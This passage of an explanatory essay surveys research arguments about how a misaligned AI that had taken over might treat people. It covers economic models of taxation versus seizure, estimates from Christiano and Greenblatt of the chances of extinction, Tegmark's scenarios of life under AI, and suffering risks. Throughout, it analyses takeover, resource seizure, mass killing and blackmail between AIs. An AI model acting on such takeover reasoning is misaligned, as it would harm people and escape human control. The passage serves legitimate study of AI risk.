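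Thompson's inequality is the same as before, except that output falls because people have lost the means or the incentive to work, not because they have left. To use invented numbers rather than Thompson's, suppose seizing everything yields 100 once and nothing afterwards, while taxing people yields 40 a year forever. If the AI's yearly discount factor is d, the taxes are worth 40 + 40d + 40d² + ... = 40/(1 − d), which is more than 100 only if d is above 0.6. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would value the taxes at 400 and choose to tax people, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 would value them at 80 and seize everything.

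Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. This is plausible if its hold on power is secure. But an AI that thought it had a 50% chance of losing power each year would have a discount factor of at most 0.5, and in this example it would seize everything now.

The result also changes completely if something else can use the land. Suppose that after seizing everything, the AI puts robots on the land and they yield 60 a year. The seizure is now worth 100 + 60d/(1 − d), which is more than 40/(1 − d) at any discount factor below 1. No amount of patience saves people. Robots don't have to be that productive to make a difference:

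| Yearly yield from robots on the seized land | Taxing people wins if |
|---|---|
| 0 | d is above 0.60 |
| 20 | d is above 0.75 |
| 30 | d is above 0.86 |
| 40 or more | Never |

Patience can even make the outcome worse for people. Suppose the war and the robots together cost 100, which uses up everything the AI gains in the first year. A seizure is then worth only the robots' later output, 60d/(1 − d). This is more than the AI would get from taxing people if d is above about 0.67, so a patient AI would invest in replacing people while an impatient one would keep collecting taxes.

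Thompson's argument about encompassing interest therefore works only if people are worth more to the AI than whatever would replace them. He assumes they are, since he assumes that a year's taxes exceed what the AI could get in a year after a seizure. That assumption is reasonable while AI depends on human workers, but much less so once it has good robots.

Thompson's answer to the possibility of slavery has the same problem. He accepts that the AI might own people, but thinks it would still give them food, education and medical care if this raised their output. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths exceeded births for generations. The planters bought more people from Africa because it was often cheaper than keeping alive the people they already owned.

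Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Based on his model, Thompson warns that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to leave people anything for next year. Short-sightedness might therefore make a takeover less likely but more brutal. His warning is weaker if a patient AI would replace people with robots.

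**Payment in advance.** In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has one chance to take from people and doesn't care what happens to them later. For this case, he borrowed from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI will steal any large stock of zinc that people produce, but if they produce only what they need themselves, there is almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more zinc must then pay first and wait for people to make it.

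Whether the AI pays depends on what else it could do with its time. Suppose the zinc is worth 10 on delivery and ignoring people is worth 7. An AI that values later zinc at 80% of zinc now would pay, because the zinc would be worth 8 to it now. At 60%, the zinc would be worth only 6, so the AI would ignore people, and they would live on what little they make for themselves.

This strategy is clever, but the AI in the model can only steal from people, trade with them or ignore them. It cannot force them to work, which a real conqueror might try. The strategy also protects only things that people have yet to make, not resources that already exist, such as zinc ore and the land above it.

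Thompson concludes from these cases that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. In his model, the AI leaves people something if any of these conditions is false. The robot example is an exception, since a patient AI with a good enough replacement for human workers would still take everything. Thompson's list is best read as applying only while human work is still worth having.

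He does briefly discuss a self-sufficient AI. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from people, though it might harm them in other ways, such as polluting the air. People could then pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they might not be able to pay enough. Villagers whose valley is about to become a reservoir might offer everything they own to stop the dam, and still offer less than the electricity is worth. A self-sufficient AI might also want nothing that people have except their land.

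### Would an AI trust its own helpers?

Replacing people would require other AIs to run the robots, and an AI might worry about losing control of them. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, used this worry to argue that a paper clip AI might never try to take over. He imagined an economy in which the strong can take whatever they like from the weak. The paper clip AI starts with no power to take anything, and Gans assumed that it could gain this power only by switching on a separate AI that specialises in accumulating power.

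The specialist would soon be stronger than the AI that created it. Since it wants power and not paper clips, it would take the paper clip AI's resources along with everyone else's. A superintelligent paper clip AI would foresee this, so it would leave the specialist switched off and buy the metal it needs. In this model, people are no worse off than if the paper clip AI did not exist.

The paper clip AI could try to build a specialist whose goal is to gather resources and hand them over. Gans replied that the specialist could never be completely sure it had gathered enough, or that its maker would not need it again. It might therefore refuse to switch itself off and keep using resources that could have become paper clips to accumulate power. People have the same difficulty specifying goals for an AI, and Gans saw no obvious reason why an AI would find it easier.

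Gans acknowledged that his argument fails if an AI can make itself more capable while keeping its original goals. Sable and Agent-4 face a similar problem in their stories, and both eventually solve it.

Gans's argument may also fail because an AI that wants help could run more copies of itself, all with the same objective, instead of building a specialist with a different one. AI agents already work in large teams. The argument gives a misaligned AI a reason to be careful with its successors, and perhaps to delay, but probably not to give up on power forever.

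### Why useful people might still not earn a living

Thompson gives comparative advantage as another reason to think people would stay useful. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each does the work for which it gives up the least.

Suppose a robot can clean 100 solar panels or assemble 20 circuit boards in a day, and a person can clean 50 panels or assemble 2 boards. The robot is better at both jobs. But if it spends half a day cleaning 50 panels, it gives up 10 boards, while a person doing the same work gives up only 2. The robot's owner therefore gains by paying the person anything less than the value of 10 boards to clean those 50 panels. Thompson expects a superintelligence to leave dull jobs to people because it could use its computing power for something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering.

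This argument correctly shows that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that people could live on what they earn. If a robot's work costs $2 a day and it can clean 50 panels in half a day, nobody will pay a person more than $1 to clean them. If food costs $3 a day, the person will starve despite having a comparative advantage in cleaning.

Horses kept a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling after the tractor arrived, but the work was often worth less than it cost to keep them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an optimistic essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, describes the fear that people will likewise become "obsolete like horses" and live on welfare from the owners of AI.

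Economists disagree about how far wages would fall. Restrepo (2025) calculated that once AI can do all economically valuable work, a person's wage will approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. In his model, wages' share of the economy shrinks toward zero, but a tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income. Restrepo writes, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that average wages will be higher than before if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

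But other resources are scarce too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if production needs something that investment cannot quickly increase, each additional worker will add less than the last. Land may be the clearest example. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that much land would generate very roughly 100 megawatt-hours a year, enough to run and cool about eight of the chips now used for AI. An AI would not have to choose between crops and solar panels while there is plenty of empty desert. If it ran out of other land, it would gain by keeping the crops only if the person they fed did more valuable work than eight chips.

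Wages also matter only if the AI respects property. People who own land or shares could live on rent or dividends without working, as some do now. An AI that could take the land without consequences would have no reason to pay the rent.

### Trading with ants

People who expect a superintelligence to ignore human offers of trade often point out that people do not trade with ants. Grace (2023) argued that this comparison is wrong about ants, which could do many things people would happily pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks or keeping pests off crops. She estimated that a colony of a million ants could clean a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

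People can't hire ants because they have no way to explain the job to them. They also can't offer a colony honey to leave the kitchen, so they poison it. An AI could talk to people, and people wouldn't have to understand its deepest thoughts to strike a bargain with it. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to get out of the way, which would save the AI the effort of removing them by force.

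Grace's argument shows that a large difference in intelligence does not by itself rule out trade. But she accepts that AIs may eventually do everything people can do, and that people would then have less to offer AIs than ants could offer people. People could also promise to move out of an AI's way, but that promise is valuable only if securing it is easier than removing them by force. A landlord might pay a tenant to leave early because going to court is expensive, but a superintelligence with an army of robots might be able to evict people very easily.

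### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Trade is only one way for unequal parties to coexist. Kiel Brennan-Marquez's *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on relations between species to argue that a powerful misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

People could wipe out bees but protect them because crops need pollination. Brennan-Marquez thinks an AI might keep people for similar reasons, or because they could become useful later. If the AI wanted a rare orchid, it could build robots to search the world, but hiring people might be easier. He accepts that the arrangement could resemble domestication.

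Jellyfish are an example of something people avoid rather than destroy. They sting, and people could probably kill enormous numbers of them, but swimming elsewhere is easier. Destroying an enemy often gets harder as the survivors grow more desperate, so even criminal gangs usually divide up territory instead of fighting to the death. Plankton are an example of something most people never think about.

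Brennan-Marquez recognises that an AI would be far more capable than any animal, but argues that this does not make catastrophe more likely. Better technology would make it easier to kill people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them. Without a reason to think one option becomes easier than the others, he expects AI to follow the patterns already common in nature.

Better technology could make an AI less willing to avoid people, because avoiding a neighbour means giving up whatever the neighbour is using. Swimmers can leave jellyfish alone because they don't need that stretch of sea, but a developer who wants to drain a lagoon and build a hotel would have to give up the hotel to spare the animals living there. As an AI got better at turning land and sunlight into whatever it wants, it would lose more by leaving them to people.

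The bees raise the same question as Thompson's taxpayers. Farmers need bees because nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate most crops. If small drones could do it for less, farmers would lose their main reason to protect bees, although many other people would still want to. An AI that only wanted to keep its options open might preserve a few thousand people instead of eight billion.

The comparison also depends on which species we count. People ignore most of the millions of species on Earth, but many live in places that people rarely use. Land mammals compete with people more directly, and they have done much worse. Most of the large ones in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, probably in large part because of hunting. By weight, wild animals now make up about 4% of the world's mammals, while livestock make up about 60% and people most of the rest.

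Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that an indifferent AI could destroy people without meaning to, as people have destroyed many rainforest species. He thinks the outcome would depend on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted to reshape the Earth into a perfect sphere would be a disaster, while one that wanted to master the board game Go exhaustively might barely affect anyone. However, Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so an AI determined to examine them all could always use more computing power.

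## Would an AI that did not need people kill them?

Suppose an AI has taken over, its robots do every job more cheaply than humans could, and it gains nothing by trading with people. It would have no economic reason to keep anyone alive, and nobody could force it to. Some researchers think it would almost certainly kill everyone. Others put the chance of extinction closer to one in four, mainly because sparing people would take a very small share of the AI's resources.

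### The case for extinction

Soares (2023) argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them because it could use their resources, including the matter in their bodies, for something else.

Living things also store energy. Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to it in a day. An AI could collect energy from both the Sun and Earth's forests, just as a well-paid lawyer will still pick up a banknote from the pavement. This is a reply to the common objection that the AI would leave Earth alone and look elsewhere because the energy in the forests is tiny compared with the Sun's output. Even if the AI never touched the forests, they would freeze once it took all the Sun's light.

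Soares also pointed out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Even if people themselves might not threaten the first AI, a second AI with different objectives could. He thought that it would be easier for the first AI to kill people than to watch them all forever.

An AI might not need to kill people to stop them from building a rival AI. Carl Shulman replied in a comment on Soares's post that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using little energy compared with what the person's body needs. Another reader suggested that the AI could destroy human technology, since eight billion people without factories could not build a rival any time soon. Most of them would probably starve, but the AI would not have to hunt down the rest.

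MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) adds that people could die as a side effect of the rapid growth of AI-run factories and power plants. It argues that waste and heat from machines that can copy themselves could make Earth uninhabitable within months. The AI would not need to decide anything about people, just as builders rarely think about the weeds on a construction site.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI started at 20 terawatts and doubled its output every month using a source such as nuclear fusion, its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight after about 13 months. Earth's average temperature would eventually rise by roughly 50°C.

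Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that changing the AI's objective would rarely protect people. An AI that wanted to learn as many truths as possible, for example, would have better ways to find them than keeping people around to talk. They conclude that an AI would keep people alive and well only if it cared about them.

All these arguments are fairly convincing for an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Soares stressed in the same post that he was not trying to show that a real AI would be indifferent.

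### What it would cost to spare people

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the light that reaches Earth, which is only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compared this share to $77 of the $170 billion fortune then held by Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire. Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to a stranger who asked for it, but that does not mean he will.

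Readers pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so he does spend much larger shares of his wealth on other people. One added that people would be asking an AI to let them keep something they already had, which is a smaller favour than a gift. Yudkowsky answered that Arnault spends money on what he wants. He meant the comparison only to refute the idea that an AI will leave people alone because the solar system is large, and it does that well.

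Paul Christiano used similar figures to argue for a more hopeful conclusion. In a reply to Soares's post, he estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. If the gain is that small, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could outweigh it, though a slight preference for killing them could matter just as much.

Christiano thought an AI that kept Earth habitable would lose resources mostly through delay, because it would have to build more slowly and might finish a month later. Most of the resources it could ever use are in other galaxies, and the expansion of the universe steadily carries some of them out of reach. If the reachable supply ran down evenly over ten billion years, a month's delay would put about one part in 120 billion of it out of reach.

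Christiano argued that an AI's preferences could easily include a minor one that favoured people. People have minor preferences of this kind themselves. They spend far more than a trillionth of what humanity produces, which is about $100 a year, on protecting wildlife, honouring gods they do not believe in and treating fictional characters well.

Slight concern for people might not save the rest of the planet, though. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 Redwood Research piece by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Moving people into shelters while the oceans boiled would take even less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take the least, perhaps a trillionth.

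### Where slight concern could come from

Training might give an AI some concern for people, because it learns from human writing and its developers reward it for treating people well. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy and have many parts, so he finds it hard to be confident that none of them favours people. He has also pointed out that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures.

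This is only one case, and companies train AI very differently from how evolution shaped humans. But the example makes it hard to argue that kindness to the powerless is an extremely rare accident. An AI might also spare people without feeling affection for them. Many drivers who would never want a pet tortoise still steer around one on the road, and one of Soares's readers suggested that an AI might learn a similar general habit of leaving others alone.

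Another reader asked why today's chatbots, which seem to care about people, were not evidence against Soares's view. Soares answered that a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring itself. Even if it did care, he expected it to care about things that tend to accompany human welfare, and a superintelligence might find ways to get those things without the welfare. For instance, an AI that valued smiles would not need happy people if it could manufacture smiling faces.

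An AI might also spare people for the sake of a reward from outside. It might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so, or think that powerful beings it can never contact would reward AIs that behave this way. The second idea, known as acausal trade, needs no messages, because each side works out what the other would probably do and acts as if they had made a deal.

A civilisation that had survived the arrival of AI could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated its makers, and reward the AI if it treats them kindly. An AI that had really won could not be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might spare people in case it was. Christiano and Greenblatt take this possibility seriously. Soares called one version of the idea "mumbojumbo", though he found it plausible that an AI might store people's brain patterns and sell them to aliens.

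These outside buyers would have to want the people now on Earth to survive. A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that aliens who valued happy lives in general could create a trillion happy beings elsewhere instead. Greenblatt thinks it would be enough for a few powers to care, since keeping people alive would take so few resources. Nobody has any evidence about what such aliens want or whether they exist, so any probability is mostly guesswork. That uncertainty weakens his estimate considerably, because he puts slightly more weight on trade than on kindness left over from training.

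### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt assumed that misaligned AIs had already taken over. He called his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he gave a probability for each way people might die:

| Cause of death | Deaths he expects | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | A 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if industrial expansion has not killed everyone | 5% |
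| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

His estimate of whether most people would survive industrial expansion starts with an 85% chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is about 68% (0.85 × 0.80). But he also gives a 30% chance that the motive is strong, meaning that the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it. He therefore lowers the chance that the motive is not enough from 20% to 15%, which raises the result to about 72% (0.85 × 0.85). Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which brings his estimate that most people survive to roughly 75%.

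The three extinction figures in the table add up to 24%, and Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average from all three causes. The overall share of people he expects to die is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

This is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that an AI would kill half of humanity and stop. It also applies only if a takeover happens. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, his figures would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction.

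In reply to Soares's 2023 post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to perhaps 20%. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%, so he and Greenblatt are much closer to each other than to people who think extinction is nearly certain.

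### When slight concern is not enough

A slight motive to spare people protects them only if the AI would lose very little by doing so. An impatient AI would lose much more if sparing them meant waiting. If it valued everything half as much for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 6%, which is 56 million times as large as a loss of one billionth. In Thompson's economic model, patience could encourage an AI to replace people with robots, but here a patient AI loses less by keeping them alive. Greenblatt adds that people could more easily offer an impatient AI a deal before it tried to take over.

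In a race between AIs, an AI that spared people could also fall behind. Suppose two AIs each own half of the world's factories, and each doubles its factories every month. If one stops building for a month to move people into shelters, its rival ends up with twice as many factories, and the first AI's share falls from a half to a third. It might then lose a war and everything it has.

Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, since none would then fall behind the others. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doubts there will be long fights over resources. If he is right, one of Christiano's main reasons to expect extinction becomes weaker.

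An AI might also neglect to save people. A large company might be willing to pay a few pounds to save a hedgehog on one of its building sites, but nobody there has the job of looking for hedgehogs. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is possible but unlikely, because an AI able to run a vast industrial expansion would probably be better than a company at handling tiny priorities.

Killing people might also make the takeover safer for the AI. If it raised the chance of success from 98% to 99%, an AI that spared people would give up about a hundredth of what it hoped to gain. That is ten million times more than a billionth, so the AI would spare people only if it cared strongly about them. The motive is strongest for an AI that can only just win. As Christiano pointed out, a much more powerful one could make itself almost perfectly safe from people while giving up almost nothing.

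Greenblatt was very unsure how many people would die this way, and thought it could be almost nobody or the majority. Failed attempts could also kill many people, especially if there were several rogue AIs and one of them had a use for a pandemic. But an AI might avoid mass killing to keep its human allies. Military coups often kill only a small share of the population, but the comparison is limited because generals who seize power usually want a country to rule.

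### A slight concern or a small share?

Some of Greenblatt's readers doubted that an AI with a slight concern for people would spend even a small share of its resources on them. One reader gave the example of an AI that loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, as many as it would gain from eight million stars, so it would give up the Sun to save them.

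But a large galaxy has about 100 billion stars. If sparing people meant losing one such galaxy, the AI would lose 100 trillion points, so it would kill them. It would do so even if that galaxy were only a billionth of all it could reach, because its choice depends on how many points it would lose, not on what share of the total they make up.

Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources. He accepted that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would probably kill people. But he pointed out that humans usually do not think this way. Even someone trying to do the most good would probably not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain another galaxy.

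His reply makes the claim clearer but harder to defend. The claim now requires training to leave an AI with a preference for living people that works like a promise to give a fixed share of one's income to charity, or like a rule against killing. Human morality suggests that such preferences can arise, but we can't infer from it how often they would arise in AI.

### Actual people or something like them?

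An AI could also care about something close to humanity and still get rid of existing people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that any slight preference for people would mix with the AI's other preferences. They compare such an AI to conservationists, who want to protect nature but might remove parasites and deadly mosquitoes if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to improve it first.

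They give several unpleasant examples but do not intend them as predictions. An AI might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber us. A reader of Greenblatt's post imagined that an AI trained to please its users would prefer crude simulated people who praised its work all day.

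Christiano thought this made harmless kindness sound rarer than it is. Someone who tried to help some creatures and found that they hated it would normally try something else. An AI that paid attention to whether people objected would not need a perfect theory of human values to realise that they did not want to die.

During their exchange, Soares became somewhat more open to the possibility that people would survive, moving towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep existing people and warp them to suit itself instead of killing them. Greenblatt would count some of those cases as deaths, because his definition includes changing someone without consent into an extremely different person. It also includes scanning someone's brain and running it as software, unless the person accepts this or would after thinking it over. So the two sides sometimes expect much the same outcome but disagree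 about whether to call it death.

### Where they really disagree

Several of the disputes among researchers are about facts: how long people would delay an industrial expansion, whether one AI would win quickly, whether rival AIs could make reliable agreements, and whether anyone elsewhere would offer something in exchange for human survival. The length of the delay matters little for a patient AI with no rivals. It would lose twelve times as much from a year's delay as from a month's, but still only a tiny share of its resources.

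Disagreements about what motives training gives an AI have a much bigger effect. The reader who imagined the praising simulations gave only a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would have any reason to keep people alive, while Greenblatt gave 85%. If the chance were 12% and a slight motive were enough 80% of the time, people would be safe from industrial expansion in only about 10% of takeovers, compared with about 75% in Greenblatt's estimate.

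That reader gave kindness from training only a 1% chance, and most of the rest of his estimate came from possible trade with aliens. He argued that if developers had made an AI care about people in the right way, it probably would not have taken over, so a takeover would be evidence that it did not care.

This argument is reasonable for strong concern. Suppose half of all powerful AIs care deeply about people, and 10% of those take over, compared with 40% of the rest. After a takeover, the chance that the AI cared deeply would be only 20% (0.05 ÷ 0.25). But an AI willing to give people only a billionth of its resources would have almost as much reason to take over as one that gave them nothing, so a takeover would be little evidence about whether it had even that slight concern.

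Greenblatt does not think the exact answer should change what people do now, because a takeover would disempower humanity either way. Christiano likewise considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10% or 90%.

Shulman thought the difference mattered for what researchers tell the public, because most people care much more about whether an AI will kill them and their families than about who controls distant galaxies. He compared overconfident predictions of extinction to a climate campaigner claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, but said he had not thought deeply about the unusual ways people might survive. He was more concerned about losing the rest of the universe than about whether humanity might end up with "a spare asteroid".

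## What could life under a dominant AI be like?

If an AI took over and some people survived, their lives could be anything from luxurious to unbearable. The possibilities differ in how well people live and in how much control they keep, meaning their power to change the arrangement they live under. People can live well with almost no control, as a small child in a loving family does, and a castaway on a desert island may starve despite making every decision.

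Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 34 possible futures on these two measures and notes that most of them involve surrendering control. That proportion is weak evidence about what will happen, because anyone can add another imagined scenario to the map.

### Tegmark's outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In some of them nobody ever builds a superintelligence, for example because a surveillance state forbids it. These six all include one:

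| Outcome | Control people keep | How well they live |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | A lot for whoever commands the AI, perhaps none for everyone else | Anything from very well to terribly |
| Protector god | They run their own affairs, but the AI could overrule them | Well, with some suffering the AI could have prevented |
| Benevolent dictator | Some over their own lives, none over the system | Very well, though some feel their lives lack purpose |
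| Zookeeper | None | Safe and fed, but miserable |
| Descendants | None in the end | Very well, until the last generation dies |
| Conquerors | None | They all die |

The benevolent dictator rules openly. In Tegmark's scenario, it divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, such as art, religion or pleasure, and lets people move between them. Everyone wears a bracelet that lets the AI watch them and, if it has to, sedate or kill them. Disease and poverty are gone. Most people are happy with the arrangement, but they could not end it if they changed their minds.

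The protector god hides so that people can feel they are running the world. It might give a researcher the idea for a cure and let her take the credit. But it cannot prevent every fatal accident without revealing itself, so it lets some people die whom it could have saved. People are therefore worse off in some ways than they would be under the dictator, in exchange for a feeling of control that may be mostly false.

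An AI zookeeper would keep some people for much the same reasons that zoos keep tigers. It would need them alive and healthy, but it would have little reason to care whether they found life worthwhile.

Humanity dies out in both the "conquerors" and "descendants" scenarios. AI conquerors kill everyone because they consider people a threat or a waste of resources. AI descendants replace humanity gently. In Tegmark's version, people raise charming robot children and have few of their own, under a worldwide one-child policy. If every couple had exactly one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and a population of eight billion would fall to one person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

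The enslaved god is the reverse case, in which people confine a superintelligence and live off its inventions. This scenario gives humans the most control, but only a handful of people may hold it, and most of humanity could be worse off under a cruel owner than under a kind AI. The AI might also escape. If it has experiences, which nobody currently knows how to test, keeping it captive could itself be a great wrong.

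### Why an AI might choose one form of subservience

An AI that still needed human workers would gain most by directing their labour. How well it treated them would depend partly on whether they could leave. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and made workers scarce. English landowners passed a law to hold wages down, but it largely failed because labourers could move to an employer who paid more. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later barred their peasants from leaving the land. An AI that ran every workplace and could track every worker could likewise stop workers from leaving. The arrangement would last only until robots did the work better, and the workers' fate would then depend on whether the AI wanted people for any other reason.

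A dominant AI might keep people in reserves, as U3 does with its few survivors in Clymer's scenario, or as pets, out of curiosity or slight concern for them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Elon Musk feared in 2015 that people would end up as an AI's pet Labradors, and has since come to accept the prospect. Many Labradors live very well, but breeders who were fond of bulldogs gave them such large heads that most litters now need a caesarean. An AI that was fond of people could likewise breed out traits it found tiresome, such as stubbornness.

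An AI that cared strongly about human welfare but not about human choice would probably make people comfortable and ignore their opinions. People could also end up in this position without any AI choosing it, if institutions gradually stopped needing them. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. People might still vote in fairly counted elections, but voters who cannot tell what a policy does have little control over it.

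Finally, an AI might want a purer form of something that people provide. The race ending of *AI 2027* mentions creatures related to humans as corgis are to wolves, who spend their days approving of whatever the AI does. The robots in that story also scan the brains of the dead and store the copies. Storing a person's genome takes less than a gigabyte, although a usable brain scan would need vastly more. An AI that wanted only information about people would have no reason to keep them alive once it had copied them. The copies might one day live again, but only if the AI decided to run them.

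### Outcomes worse than death

An AI with excellent medicine could keep a person alive and in pain for centuries. Researchers use the term s-risks (suffering risks) for futures with far more suffering than anything in history.

Most of them think such futures are much less likely than extinction. An AI whose goal is to make paper clips has no use for anyone's pain, and torturing people takes more effort than killing or ignoring them. An AI would cause suffering on purpose only if the suffering were useful to it or its goal were about people in some twisted way.

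An AI could threaten to cause suffering to get what it wants. Suppose one AI cares about people and a rival does not. The rival could threaten to torture a million people unless the first AI gives up its territory, and the more the first AI cares, the better the threat works. The researcher Tobias Baumann has suggested a partial defence: giving an AI a second, harmless concern that blackmailers would target instead. For example, the AI might hate the thought of anyone painting a certain rock green. A rival would then threaten to paint the rock, and nobody would be hurt if it did. This only works if the AI gives in to threats against the rock as readily as it would have to threats against people.

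Suffering could also come from a near miss, in which developers teach an AI what people value and then make a small mistake. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a coding error reversed the sign of the ratings. The raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the problem in the morning. A mistake like this is dangerous only in a system that has learned a good deal about human values, so the risk arises when alignment almost succeeds.

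People could also be the cause. Someone who commanded an enslaved god could order it to torture their enemies, as many rulers have ordered their jailers to do. This would not require a misaligned AI, and it is probably the easiest of these outcomes to imagine. None of the arguments gives a usable probability, but the outcomes are so bad that even a small chance of them might deserve attention.

### Is comfortable subservience a catastrophe?

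Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes inescapable dystopias as well as extinction. By either definition, a pleasant reserve on Earth could be a catastrophe even if everyone in it lived happily to 120, because their descendants could never choose to settle around another star or live differently on Earth.

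Bostrom and Ord value control mainly for what humanity could do with it, so losing control to an AI might not count as an existential catastrophe under their definitions. If the AI filled the galaxy with wonderful things, intelligent life from Earth would arguably have fulfilled its potential, even if people only looked on. Carlsmith allowed for this possibility when he gave only a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

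Someone who thinks that only welfare counts might call the reserve the best thing that ever happened to its inhabitants. If an AI ended hunger and dementia, it would be strange to tell a recovered patient that she was living through a disaster. Most people have never had much say in how the world works anyway. A medieval peasant had none, and a single voter in a country of 100 million almost never decides an election.

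Even people who care only about welfare, and not about control for its own sake, have a good reason to want a way to end a dominant AI's rule. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because governments that have to face voters and newspapers act before people starve. An AI that nobody can remove is under no such pressure. If there were a 1% chance each century that its goals changed in a way that ruined human lives, this would more likely than not happen within about 7,000 years, a short time for a species that has existed for some 300,000.

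The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave whose master is always kind is still unfree, because she can do as she likes only while he allows it. On this view, an AI's control over people would matter even if the AI never changed. Many people share Pettit's intuition, but it is less clear how much comfort they would give up for this kind of freedom.

The protector god raises the harder question of whether feeling in control is enough. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that most people would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they wanted, because they want to do things, not just feel that they have done them. Felipe De Brigard later asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real life outside it, nearly half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be a dislike of change,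 in which case people born under a protector god might not want to know about it.

### AI as humanity's heir

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec regarded thinking machines as humanity's offspring and expected people to leave the future to them, as parents leave it to their children. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who thinks that making a successor may be humanity's purpose. Teslo writes that this view does not seem popular, though she has overheard people in San Francisco say they would accept the disappearance of all humans if something better took their place.

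Parents do not usually have to die early to make room for their children, which weakens the appealing comparison between AIs and children. The comparison also assumes that the AIs would have lives worth living. Tegmark worried that AIs might behave intelligently without experiencing anything, in which case no conscious being would inherit the galaxy. An AI that cared only about paper clips would be a poor heir even if it did have experiences.

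People often justify putting themselves ahead of animals by pointing to their richer thoughts and feelings. A being whose thoughts and feelings were richer than ours could use the same argument to put itself ahead of people, and a still more advanced being could later use it against the first. Anyone who rejects this reasoning has to explain why humans count for more than their abilities would suggest, perhaps as a parent puts her own child first without claiming that the child is superior.

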